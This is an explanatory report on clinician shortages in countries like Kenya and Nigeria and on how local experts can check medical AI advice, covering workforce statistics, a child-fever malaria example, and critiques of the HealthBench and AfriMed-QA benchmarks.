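# Clinician shortages in low-income countries and the expert review of medical AI for local practice

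## How many clinicians there are, and what a local reviewer has to know

Large language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce written answers, now give medical advice in countries with few doctors. A nurse in a village clinic may ask one for a second opinion on a rash, and a parent may ask one about a cough. Much of the medical writing these models learn from comes from rich countries, where the common diseases, available drugs and treatment rules are different. Advice that is sound in Berlin can therefore be wrong in western Kenya, so someone has to judge whether it fits local practice, meaning what counts as right care in a place given its diseases, drugs, tests, referral routes and national guidelines.

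The natural judge of the advice is a local reviewer, meaning a clinician who now practises in the health system where people will use it. "Clinician" here means anyone trained to diagnose and treat patients, including physicians, clinical officers (non-physician clinicians, common in East Africa) and, in many countries, nurses. But the places with the most to gain from the advice have the fewest clinicians to check it. How much this matters depends partly on the number of clinicians and partly on how much checking people want done.

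### Physicians per 10,000 people

The usual measure is physician density, the number of doctors per 10,000 people. The newest comparable figures come from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, a long-running research programme that estimates illness and health care for every country. *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026) estimates that the world had 15.1 million doctors in 2023, or 18.8 per 10,000 people. The table gives the paper's 2023 estimates for five countries in Africa and South Asia, with Germany for contrast. All figures are per 10,000 people, and the range beside each doctor figure is the 95% uncertainty interval.

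| Place | Doctors | Nurses and midwives | Community health workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 9.5 (6.7–13.1) | 13.2 | 34.6 |
| Kenya | 3.0 (1.3–6.6) | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Nigeria | 1.7 (0.8–3.5) | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| India | 10.5 (6.1–18.0) | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Pakistan | 8.4 (5.1–12.6) | 10.4 | 3.0 |
| Germany | 52.1 (43.5–59.6) | 142.4 | 0.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.9 (2.2–4.5) | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| South Asia | 10.0 (6.6–15.7) | 11.9 | 13.6 |

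Germany has about seventeen times as many doctors per head as Kenya and thirty times as many as Nigeria. The estimates have wide intervals, and Kenya's true figure could be less than half its estimate or more than double it. That uncertainty matters for any review programme planned around "three doctors per 10,000".

Rwanda's figure is doubtful. It implies roughly 13,000 doctors for about 14 million people, whereas the World Health Organization (WHO) series showed little more than one doctor per 10,000 people around 2019. Medical schools could not have increased the number of doctors eightfold in four years, so most of the difference must come from how doctors were counted. The GBD collaborators warn that some labour force surveys have small samples and that national job titles can be a poor match for the international list of occupations. Either problem could have led to other health workers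 being counted as doctors. For Rwanda, the older, lower count is probably safer to use.

Estimates of how many doctors are enough depend on the method. The GBD collaborators compared each country's doctor density with its score on an index of effective health coverage, which combines 23 indicators for different kinds of service. They fitted a curve along the top of the data to show the best score expected at each density. The curve reaches 80 out of 100, a level they call moderate, at 23.8 doctors per 10,000 people, and it reaches 90 at 37.1. By the lower threshold, the world lacks 7.1 million doctors, including 2.6 million in South Asia and 2.5 million in sub-Saharan Africa. The two regions account for nearly three quarters of the shortfall, and no country in either reaches that threshold.

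The threshold is a minimum for a single profession, and the collaborators call their shortage figures aspirational. A country with many nurses may reach the same coverage with fewer doctors. WHO instead compares countries with the median density and estimates a global shortage of 15.4 million health workers of all kinds. The GBD method gives a shortage of 34.4 million for doctors, nurses and midwives, dentists and pharmacists alone.

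An older WHO benchmark counts doctors, nurses and midwives together. According to Our World in Data, which republishes international statistics, the *World Health Report* of 2006 set it at at least 25 per 10,000 people for adequate primary care. By the GBD estimates, Kenya has about 24, India and Rwanda between 22 and 23, Pakistan about 19, and Nigeria between 17 and 18. Rwanda's figure would drop to about 14 if the older doctor count is right. Kenya looks much better off by this benchmark than by physician density because most of its clinicians are not physicians.

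### Why counts and estimates disagree

WHO's figures begin as national counts, which an official in each country submits through an online system called the National Health Workforce Accounts. The shared definition of medical doctors includes generalists, specialists and doctors whose type isn't recorded. But according to WHO's notes on the indicator, which the World Bank's *Goal 3* reproduces in an edition with data up to 2018, some countries report only practising doctors and others report everyone on the register. Regulators often fail to update those registers, so a doctor who left Nigeria for London ten years ago may still be counted as a Nigerian doctor. Private, military, charitable and church-run services tend to be undercounted. The first error makes the count too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody can tell from the published number which is larger.

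The WHO Regional Office for Africa says that the 47 countries in its region could report data for 26% of health occupations in 2013 and 81% in 2022. A rise in a country's count of health workers over that period may therefore come partly from better reporting.

The GBD estimates start from many of the same administrative records and add household surveys and censuses, which ask people whether they work and at what. Surveys count doctors in private practice whom the ministry overlooks, and exclude registered doctors who have retired. The collaborators adjusted the administrative figures to align with the surveys, then ran a three-step model. The first step is a regression that predicts each country's density from its level of development, its health spending per person and the share of its workers in professional jobs. The second smooths the differences between prediction and data, and the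 third weighs the smoothed curve against the country's own data points and estimates the uncertainty. Where data are thin, the result relies more on data from similar countries and neighbouring years. The GBD collaborators note that their data were concentrated in high-income countries, so the estimates for low-income countries rely most on data from elsewhere.

The count of health workers can vary widely depending on which occupations are included. Ghana News Agency's *Africa's Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026) reported a WHO figure of 2.67 million health workers in the African Region in 2024, or 23.7 per 10,000 people. The GBD figure for sub-Saharan Africa in 2023 is 41.2 per 10,000. The regions differ slightly (Algeria belongs to WHO's African Region and to the GBD's North Africa), but the GBD's longer list of occupations probably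 explains most of the gap. Its total includes personal care workers, traditional practitioners and about ten community health workers per 10,000 people. Community health workers are residents with short training who give basic care and refer patients onward. They would often be the ones using an AI adviser, but few of them could grade its advice.

### What a national average hides

Doctors are concentrated in cities, so Our World in Data warns that average densities give an incomplete picture of the staff available to the whole population. In a hypothetical country with 3 doctors per 10,000 people, where 70% of the population is rural and two thirds of the doctors live in towns, the towns have 6.7 doctors per 10,000 people and the countryside has 1.4. A project that recruits reviewers in the capital will find them easily, but many of them will not have worked in a rural clinic since their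 internship.

The average also mixes specialties and sectors. A cardiologist in a private hospital and a general doctor in a district hospital each count as one doctor, although only the general doctor is likely to treat malaria every week with whatever the public supply chain has delivered. The GBD collaborators say that their estimates omit specialty, sector, pay and part-time work, among other things, and that two countries with the same density can face very different constraints.

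Physician density excludes clinical officers, who deliver most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and a one-year internship. The GBD tables group them under "other health workers" with physiotherapists, laboratory technicians, opticians and several other occupations, so Kenya's figure of 3.0 doctors per 10,000 people does not count the clinicians most Kenyan patients see. Nurses have their own column, and in many rural facilities they diagnose and prescribe. They too are unevenly distributed across the world. Health Policy Watch's *Critical Global Shortage of Nurses Undermines Universal Healthcare* (2025) reported, from a WHO survey of the profession, that high-income countries have 17% of the world's people and 46% of its nurses.

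Clinicians who emigrate lose touch with current local practice, which a head count does not show. The WHO report that Ghana News Agency covered found that 15 African countries had together lost nearly 200,000 nurses and 3,500 doctors within two years, largely to retirement and migration. A Ghanaian nurse who now works in Manchester still knows what severe malaria looks like, but she no longer has this year's edition of the Ghanaian guideline or knows which drugs have run out in Tamale, so she does not count as a local reviewer.

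Multiplying the density of doctors by a country's population gives a rough ceiling on the number of possible reviewers. Kenya has about 55 million people and so perhaps 16,500 doctors, with a plausible range from 7,000 to 36,000. That is plenty for a panel of thirty, but there may not be thirty who have free hours and know the guideline for the clinics where the AI will run. Clinical officers and nurses raise the ceiling, as do trained clinicians without a job, who are left out of counts of employed workers.

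### Four kinds of local knowledge, and a child with fever

A local reviewer knows which illnesses are common enough to suspect first and which drugs and tests a given facility really has. The reviewer also knows the national treatment guideline, the health ministry's written instructions on how to diagnose and treat a condition, often by level of facility. For referrals, the reviewer knows where the nearest hospital is, how a patient gets there, how long it takes and whether the family can pay.

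A single case involves all four. A three-year-old has had a fever for two days, and her temperature is 38.7°C. She is alert and drinking, her neck is not stiff, and the clinician finds no cough, rash or other obvious cause.

Suppose first that her mother has carried her to a rural dispensary, a small clinic with a nurse and no doctor, in a part of western Kenya with a high risk of malaria. The standard reference is WHO's *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* chart booklet (2014), a set of step-by-step charts for children under five that ministries adapt to their own countries. The nurse checks for danger signs: whether the child cannot drink, vomits everything, has had convulsions, or is lethargic or unconscious. She finds none and tests for malaria, because the booklet calls for a test in every child with fever in a high-risk area. If the test is positive, she gives the country's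 first-line oral antimalarial and a dose of paracetamol for the high temperature, tells the mother which signs mean she should return at once, and asks her to bring the child back in three days if the fever lasts. If the test is negative, she looks for another cause and gives an antibiotic only if she identifies a bacterial one.

In a general practice in England, the doctor would assess the same child using *Fever in under 5s* (2019), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the English health service. It sorts symptoms and signs into green, amber and red according to the risk of serious illness. This child's signs are green, so she can go home with advice on what her parents should watch for. For a fever with no clear source, the guideline recommends a urine test and advises against oral antibiotics. It also advises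 against giving paracetamol solely to bring the temperature down. Malaria comes up only in a question about recent travel.

An AI answer of "no danger signs, likely viral, care for her at home" would therefore be close to correct in England but a serious error at the dispensary, because untreated malaria can kill a small child within days. The reverse error, giving a malaria test to an English child who has never been abroad, is milder because it wastes only a little blood and money.

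A reviewer from outside could go wrong on the differences in detail without noticing. An English doctor who graded the dispensary answer might take off a mark for the routine paracetamol, or for the missing urine test, which the dispensary may be unable to do. The same doctor would very likely remember malaria, because every medical student learns that African children get it. Fewer outsiders would know which antimalarial the ministry currently recommends first, or whether dispensaries have it.

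A clinician's local knowledge may not apply across the whole country. Malaria risk varies widely within Kenya, and in low-risk areas the WHO booklet recommends a malaria test only when the fever has no obvious cause. A paediatrician who has worked only in Nairobi could be a worse judge of the dispensary answer than a nurse from the lakeshore.

If the child becomes drowsy and stops drinking, the WHO booklet classes her illness as very severe febrile disease. The nurse gives a first dose of an injectable antimalarial and a first dose of an antibiotic, takes steps to prevent low blood sugar, and refers her urgently to hospital. The first doses matter because the journey may take hours. In England the same signs are classed as red, and the child goes straight to emergency hospital care, usually a short ambulance ride away. "Take her to hospital immediately" is good advice in both places, but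 at the dispensary it omits the treatment she needs before the journey. A reviewer who has never had to send a child forty kilometres on a motorcycle may still give it full marks.

### Three kinds of review

Whether a country has enough people with this knowledge depends on how many answers they have to read. There are three kinds of review, and their workloads differ by orders of magnitude.

In the smallest arrangement, clinicians build a test once. They write vignettes (short written patient cases) and a rubric for each (a list of criteria for grading an answer). The fever case could be a vignette, with "advises a malaria test" as one line of its rubric. Developers can then run every new model against the same set. A few dozen people can do this work even in a country with Nigeria's density of clinicians, and once the test is complete, they only need to revise it when the ministry changes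 a guideline. However, any mistake in a rubric affects every use of the test, and the test covers only the situations its writers thought of.

To grade a sample, clinicians read some of the answers a system has given, in a trial or in ordinary use, and estimate how often it errs. The sample size depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on whether the system has answered a hundred thousand questions or ten million. If about 5% of answers contain an error, estimating that rate to within two percentage points at the usual 95% confidence takes about 460 answers, by the standard formula 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02².

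Reviewers have to read more answers to estimate how often rare, dangerous errors occur. If they find none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 dangerous answers in a million. Measuring the rate separately for each language, level of clinic and new version of the model multiplies the work, because each figure requires its own sample. The work doubles if two clinicians grade every answer independently, which is the only way to learn their inter-rater agreement, meaning how often they reach the same verdict.

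The third kind is to check every answer in use, so that a clinician reads each piece of advice before the patient acts on it, or soon after. The work grows in proportion to the number of users, so clinician density becomes a hard limit. Suppose every Kenyan asked an AI system one health question a month. For every 10,000 people, three doctors would have to check 120,000 answers a year. Each doctor would check 40,000, or about 110 a day, including weekends, in addition to seeing patients. If the twenty or so nurses and midwives shared the work, each clinician would check about 14 answers a day, which is still a heavy addition to a full clinic.

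Checking every answer is more feasible when the user is a clinician who would have seen the patient anyway. A nurse at a dispensary can compare the AI's suggestion with the child she is examining and accept or reject it without a second reviewer. This check is only as reliable as her knowledge of the guideline, and she may well have consulted the AI because she was unsure of the guideline.

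## HealthBench, a test written by physicians from 60 countries

HealthBench is the largest open test that clinicians write once and developers reuse for every new model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released it in May 2025 with a paper by Rahul Arora and colleagues. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 rubric criteria for grading the replies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who "have practiced in 60 countries". The test might spare those countries from having to find their own reviewers, but only if the rubrics suit local practice in places like Kenya or Pakistan.

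### From conversation to score

A language model wrote most of the conversations from lists that physicians had drawn up, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench. Others came from people deliberately trying to make a model fail. OpenAI kept the conversations that were relevant, realistic and consistent, and physicians then wrote a rubric for each. The rubrics have a median of 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the physicians' work took 11 months. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, positive for something the reply should contain and negative for an error.

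Every conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, then serves as the model grader, an LLM that grades in place of a person. It takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the reply meets it. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of the test, reproduce the grader's instructions. The grader must reject a criterion if the reply misses any part of it, although a reply need not include every item in a list that begins with "such as". The score for one conversation is then:

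points from all criteria met ÷ sum of all positive points in the rubric

A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

A Kenyan clinical officer might write the rubric below for the feverish three-year-old at the dispensary in western Kenya. The last column shows the grades for a reply that calls the fever probably viral, recommends paracetamol and care at home, and lists the signs that mean the mother should return at once.

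| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a malaria test today | +10 | No |
| Lists the signs that mean the child must return at once | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends paracetamol for the high temperature | +5 | Yes |
| Asks the mother to come back in three days if the fever lasts | +3 | No |
| Recommends an antibiotic with no sign of a bacterial cause | −8 | No |

The positive points add up to 25 and the reply earns 12, so it scores 0.48. If it had also recommended an antibiotic, its total would have dropped to 4 points and its score to 0.16. The reply leaves out the step most likely to save the child's life and still gets nearly half marks, because points earned on other criteria can make up for those it misses. *ClinConsensus* uses a threshold instead, partly to avoid this.

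Suppose instead that an English general practitioner had written the rubric from the guidance she knows, with 7 points for the warning signs, 5 for a urine test, and minus 4 for giving paracetamol only to lower the temperature. The correct advice for the dispensary (malaria test, paracetamol, warning signs, a return visit) would earn 3 points out of 12, or 0.25. The grader applied the rubric correctly in both cases. The score depends on the local practice that the rubric's writer knows, so it matters who the 262 physicians were.

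### Where the physicians had practised

The phrase "have practiced in 60 countries" counts every country that appears anywhere in the physicians' careers. The count would still be 60 if 203 physicians had only ever worked in the United States and the other 59 had each worked in a different country outside it. The real panel was surely more mixed than that, but neither this count nor OpenAI's other headline figures, 49 languages and 26 specialties, show how mixed it was.

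Later accounts tend to shorten the phrase. *Medmarks* describes the panel as "262 physicians from 60 countries", which suggests that they live and work in those countries. A physician who qualified in Lagos but has spent the last fifteen years in Houston adds Nigeria to the list, but like the Ghanaian nurse in Manchester, she isn't a local reviewer. The physicians from this network who later rated patient visits at clinics in Nairobi were not necessarily local reviewers either.

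OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes, and one of them, "global health", concerns how well a reply suits its setting. It is the largest theme, with 1,098 conversations (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*). GPT-4.1 scored 0.398 on it, against 0.479 overall. A language model wrote most of HealthBench's conversations, so a conversation in this theme set in a rural clinic is probably one that a model developed from something a physician had listed, and only rarely a record of a real situation.

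Physicians disagreed about global health replies about as often as they did across HealthBench overall. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Usually two of them had independently decided whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. By theme, disagreement was highest for context seeking (whether a reply asks for missing information), at 30.0%, followed by emergency referrals, at 25.8%, and lowest for replies under uncertainty, at 19.2%. The rate for global health therefore lies between 19.2% and 25.8%.

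This agreement is only limited reassurance, because the judgements cover just 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, not the thousands of specific ones about a particular drug or test. The physicians are also anonymous in the released data, and Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer even their specialties from the cases they graded. Nobody can use these data to check whether a physician in Kisumu and one in Boston marked the same reply differently. Agreement also doesn't show that a judgement is right for local practice, since two outsiders can share the same wrong assumption.

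They found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, but didn't change when the medicine itself was uncertain. Vignettes for local review might therefore get more consistent grades if they state the level of the facility and the tests it has. The gain would be modest, because missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

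The model grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a range of 55% to 75% for both. A grader that reproduces the physicians' judgements will also reproduce any blind spots they share.

### The Kenyan critique and the count of malaria cases

Two months after the release, a largely Kenyan team argued in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) that HealthBench relies on expert opinion when it should rely on strong clinical evidence, and so risks turning the habits of individual doctors and regions into a standard. They also argued that it covers neglected tropical diseases thinly and that its largely Western clinical assumptions conflict with guidelines elsewhere. They proposed tying each criterion to a dated edition of a treatment guideline and weighting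 it by the strength of the evidence. Kenyan and Nigerian test builders have also taken this approach.

The critique was an argument, not an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists it among twelve African projects on AI evaluation and classes it as one of two that assessed other people's methods or evidence without running any models. The paper also counts it among the few cases in which Africans had full authority over the framework. The critique's claims can still be tested, because OpenAI published the conversations and rubrics and other researchers have since examined them.

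The claim about diseases is well supported. For *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label 18,707 consumer questions from six public tests, including HealthBench. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 questions and found 97% of the labels reasonable. Malaria came up in 39 of the 18,707 questions and tuberculosis in 25. Only 6.4% of all the questions concerned children.

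These counts pool all six tests, but they still give an upper limit for HealthBench. Rajkomar and colleagues first removed 1,327 questions from health professionals. Even if all of those and all 39 malaria questions came from HealthBench, malaria would account for about 1% of its remaining 3,673 conversations. Any malaria questions from professionals would be additional. Sleeping sickness and schistosomiasis, which are on WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases, are probably even rarer in the test than malaria and tuberculosis, which are not on the list.

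Thirty-nine cases are too few to show that a model is safe for malaria. If a model handled all of them without a dangerous error, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be about 7%. A high overall score on HealthBench is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe to use in a dispensary that diagnoses malaria every day.

### Rubrics that assume a country

The best evidence on clinical assumptions comes from Japan. In September 2025, Hisada, Endo and colleagues used an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify all 5,000 conversations, along with their rubrics, by whether they would suit Japan. It classified 4,106 conversations (82.1%) as directly applicable, 716 (14.3%) as applicable with adjustments and 133 (2.7%) as inapplicable. The published counts omit the remaining 45.

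The rubrics were much less suitable, with only 1,956 (39.1%) directly applicable, 2,855 needing adjustment and 189 inapplicable. The audit describes these as counts of criteria, but they add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model seems to have given each conversation's whole rubric one label. A single foreign telephone number among eleven criteria could then have kept a rubric from being labeled directly applicable. The share of individual criteria that don't suit Japan is therefore probably well below 60%.

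Some of the mismatches are mundane. A person with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommended tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) among other sources of protein. The grader marked the criterion unmet because the rubric listed foods like cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. An answer that recommended beans and dried fish to a patient in Kenya might fail in the same way. Other mismatches involve safety. One rubric accepted short unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, on the scalp, but in Japan the drug requires a prescription.

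No clinician checked the audit, and later work by some of the same researchers gives reason to be cautious about its percentages. For *JHealthBench-L*, GPT-5.5 estimated how much adaptation each of 79 cases needed. It agreed with the first physician to review each case on 48 of the conversations but only 33 of the rubrics. Two physicians agreed with each other on the rubrics in 43 of 80 cases, so how much adaptation a rubric needs is partly subjective.

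That project also measured how using an unadapted rubric affects the grades. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues compared a plain machine translation of the 79 cases with a version that Japanese physicians had adapted. Where the conversation was identical in both, they graded the same replies under each set of criteria. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed. Regrading under unchanged criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, so noise can explain less than half of the changes.

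In one case a user described acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The translated rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and deducted points for not telling the user to take aspirin. The reply scored 0.51 under that rubric and 0.84 under the Japanese one. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, which complicates the claim that HealthBench has a Western bias. Its rubrics carry assumptions from many countries, including Brazil and Russia, depending on which country each conversation's writer had in mind. A Kenyan user would encounter a mix of rules from other countries. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), which examines HealthBench's treatment of sexual and reproductive health, raises a similar concern about contraceptive methods and diet.

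The 82% figure applies to Japan, and only a Kenyan audit could establish what share of the conversations would suit Kenya. Japan is a rich country with well-equipped hospitals, so the audit there mostly found differences in telephone numbers, insurance, approved drugs and food. Criteria that assume a laboratory, a refrigerator or an ambulance would rarely be a problem in Japan, but they would matter most at a dispensary and would lower the share for Kenya. However, some of the conversations that don't suit Japan may come from the global health theme and suit Kenya fairly well.

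The Japanese project shows roughly what such an audit would cost. An LLM drafted changes to the cases with citations to Japanese sources, five physicians revised them, and two others then reviewed each case. The budget was one physician-hour per case, and the total pay was about 860,000 yen, or roughly 11,000 yen a case. At that pace, all 5,000 conversations would take 5,000 hours, or about three physicians working full time for a year (1,700 hours each). Even Kenya could supply that many hours. It is less certain that the method would work as well there, since it relies on an LLM being able to look up local drugs, services and guidelines online.

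The physicians accepted the LLM's draft for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. The reviewers found five criteria that looked Japanese but still contained a foreign assumption. In one, the draft had substituted a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question, an error that a reviewer from outside Japan would probably have missed.

### Expert opinion and whose guidelines support it

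*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test built from guidelines, supports Mutisya and colleagues' complaint about expert opinion. It objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted each point without a stated reason, and that nothing links the rubrics to the medical evidence. This criticism favors its own test, but the Japanese physicians found concrete examples of faulty scoring. In a conversation about postpartum depression, a reply could lose 10 points for suggesting a change to the timing of an antidepressant without first consulting the psychiatrist, but gain 7 for suggesting that the patient split or skip a dose. The conflict arose because OpenAI had merged criteria from several physicians. Another rubric took off 8 points for correct instructions on what to do while waiting for an ambulance.

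Errors like these appear to be uncommon. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues counted about 20 medical corrections among 1,022 criteria, roughly 2%. Their sample wasn't random, so the rate for the whole test could differ.

A larger check concerns HealthBench Professional, a companion test that OpenAI released in April 2026. It has 525 cases and uses questions that clinicians ask in their work. In *Position*, an August paper on what medical AI should learn from, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) compared the test's criteria with clinical guidelines. They set aside 150 criteria as non-clinical. Guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) and contradicted 28 (3%). Kaul and Khurshid found nothing in the guidelines on another 67 and classed the last 9 as gaps in the evidence.

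Expert opinion mostly agreed with guidelines, at least for questions from clinicians. This weakens the general Kenyan argument, since the physicians evidently weren't writing down personal habits. The more specific worry about regional bias remains, because the counts don't separate the guidelines by country. Kaul and Khurshid worked at Harvard Medical School and an affiliated institute, and their example of official drug information is labels from the United States regulator. If the guidelines were mainly American or European, the result would show that physicians with experience of rich countries agree with the guidelines of rich countries.

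The child with fever shows how much the choice of guideline can matter. WHO's chart booklet supports a criterion that rewards paracetamol for a temperature of 38.7°C, but the English guideline advises against the drug if the only purpose is to lower the temperature. A check against the English guideline might therefore count the criterion as contradicted. For blood pressure, the Japanese team had to replace the American Heart Association's stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. To learn whether HealthBench Professional suits Kenya, someone would have to repeat the check with Kenya's national guidelines, and the count of 881 would probably fall.

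Mutisya and colleagues want guidelines as the standard. Kaul and Khurshid regard guidelines as another form of human opinion, coarse and often lacking detail about how patients differ. They want developers to train and test models on records of what happened to real patients after treatment. Their case is stronger in principle, because guidelines can be wrong. But a dispensary seldom learns what happened to a child after she went home, and until such records exist, a national guideline is the more practical standard for grading advice there.

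### Scores of recent models

The table shows recent scores on a 100-point scale. The tests used different models and cases, so only scores on the same test are comparable.

| Test | Who answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 47.9 |
| Japanese edition of HealthBench, 79 cases (October 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62.7 |
| Japanese edition | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.3 |
| Japanese edition | GPT-6.1-Sol | 57.4 |
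| Japanese edition | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.0 |
| HealthBench Professional (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 43.7 |

The figures for HealthBench Professional come from OpenAI's launch chart, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* notes that the company tested its own models on a benchmark it had built. About a third of the cases come from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest conversations. Scores are also adjusted for length, as *InclusionMed*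 (2026) explains, because longer replies can otherwise earn more points.

The physicians scored 43.7 with web access and unlimited time. Few doctors write down every item a rubric might list, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean unsafe advice. A nurse in Kenya who replied "test for malaria, treat if positive, come back at once if she stops drinking" would also lose points for leaving out items on the rubric.

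The Japanese results also matter when choosing a model. Qwen3-8B is a small open model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, which could suit a clinic with a poor internet connection. It trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 22 points on the machine-translated version and by 31 on the version that Japanese physicians had adapted. A health ministry that relied on the machine-translated version would have underestimated how much performance it gave up by choosing the smaller model.

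## AfriMed-QA, exam questions gathered from African medical schools

A test can also be built from local questions, so that nobody has to adapt it to local practice afterwards. For *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 questions in English from over 60 medical schools in 16 countries, covering 32 specialties. Their partners included Google, the Federation of African Medical Students' Association and Intron Health, which develops language software for African users. Intron's founder, Tobi Olatunji, trained as a doctor in Nigeria, according to Georgia Tech's *New Dataset Makes Health Chatbots Like Google's MedGemma More Mindful*.

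### Professors, students and lay people

| Kind of question | Who wrote it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Professors | 3,910 |
| Short answer | Professors | 359 |
| Multiple choice | Medical trainees and clinicians | 129 |
| Short answer | Medical trainees and clinicians | 877 |
| Consumer question | Clinicians and lay people | 10,000 |

The 3,910 multiple-choice questions from professors are the core of the test, and most published scores are based on them. Consumer questions make up two thirds of the collection. Contributors wrote them by reading a prompt about an illness, such as a roommate with stomach pain, and thinking of something they might ask a doctor. None came from patients. Few of these questions have a human answer to compare with a model's. The collection has human answers for 5,444 questions, and if every exam question has one, only about 170 consumer questions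 do.

The project recruited trainees and clinicians through medical associations, social media and Intron's existing contributors. It paid $5 to $100 an hour, depending on the task and expertise, and accepted at most 300 questions from each contributor. Intron Health's public release of the data, *AfriMed-QA v2*, records whether each contributor with a health background reported being a student, a resident or a senior doctor.

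Medical students can write exam questions whose answers others can look up, and this takes less time away from clinics than having doctors write them. But students are not yet clinicians, so they cannot serve as local reviewers, and they lack experience of treating patients during the weeks when the first-line drug has run out.

A team of clinicians checked questions, answers and explanations against "authoritative clinical reference material", which could be an international textbook or a national treatment guideline. The project kept only contributors with at least 80% positive ratings. The professors gave no explanations with their multiple-choice answers, which makes it harder for a later reviewer to tell whether an answer reflects local practice or is out of date.

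### How much of Africa the questions cover

Three of the 16 countries, the Philippines, the United States and Australia, are outside Africa and supplied 369 questions between them. Nigeria supplied half of the collection, and Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana together supplied 92%. The collection has no questions from Ethiopia, Egypt or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the most populous African countries after Nigeria, or from any French-speaking country.

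The professors' multiple-choice questions came from only five countries. The last column of the table gives the share that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered correctly.

| Country | Questions | Largest specialties | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 1,495 | General surgery (242), infectious disease (171) | 82% |
| Nigeria | 1,452 | Obstetrics and gynaecology (312), paediatrics (286) | 73% |
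| Kenya | 562 | Obstetrics and gynaecology (200), general surgery (109) | 87% |
| Malawi | 347 | Paediatrics (74), ophthalmology (59) | 85% |
| South Africa | 54 | Paediatrics (54) | 70% |

Ghana and Nigeria account for three quarters of these questions. Obstetrics and gynaecology, paediatrics, general surgery and pathology make up just over half. Infectious disease has 184 questions, under 5% of the total, of which 171 are from Ghana and only 12 were written by Kenyan professors. Family medicine has five. A high score is therefore some evidence of how a model would do on the final exams of a Ghanaian or Nigerian teaching hospital, but very little evidence of how it would do in a dispensary in western Kenya.

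### Which questions need local knowledge

One multiple-choice question asks which disease common in Africa is caused by the parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* and spread by tsetse fly bites. A student in Berlin can identify it as sleeping sickness as well as a doctor in Uganda can, because the answer requires only textbook knowledge of parasites.

Another question describes a 29-year-old woman with six months of muscle weakness and pain, muscle wasting, a raised muscle enzyme and a positive HIV test. The listed answer is polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles. Any physician could reach it, but a careful candidate might hesitate because another option is "myopathy", a general word for muscle disease that includes polymyositis. The question does not cover the difficult local decision of what to do next if the hospital cannot do a muscle biopsy.

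In a consumer example from Intron Health's documentation, the prompt describes a friend who feels feverish and lightheaded and thinks she has malaria. The contributor asks how many days the friend should wait, to be sure of her symptoms, before she sees a doctor. As with the feverish child at the dispensary, a good answer depends on the malaria risk where she lives and on where she can get a test.

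Questions of this last kind seem to be a minority, at least among the exam questions. Clinicians who rated multiple-choice answers also marked, from 1 to 5, whether the question required African local expertise. Only about 16% of the roughly 14,500 ratings were above the minimum of 1, so in the rest the clinicians judged that the question needed no African expertise.

Naming an African place doesn't make a question local either. Models did better on questions that mention African cities or countries than on the professors' questions, a result Olatunji and colleagues found counter-intuitive. One explanation is that trainees wrote most of the questions with place names and made them easier. The place name may also help, because "recent travel to Uganda" is a strong hint of a tropical infection.

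### The tests of 30 models

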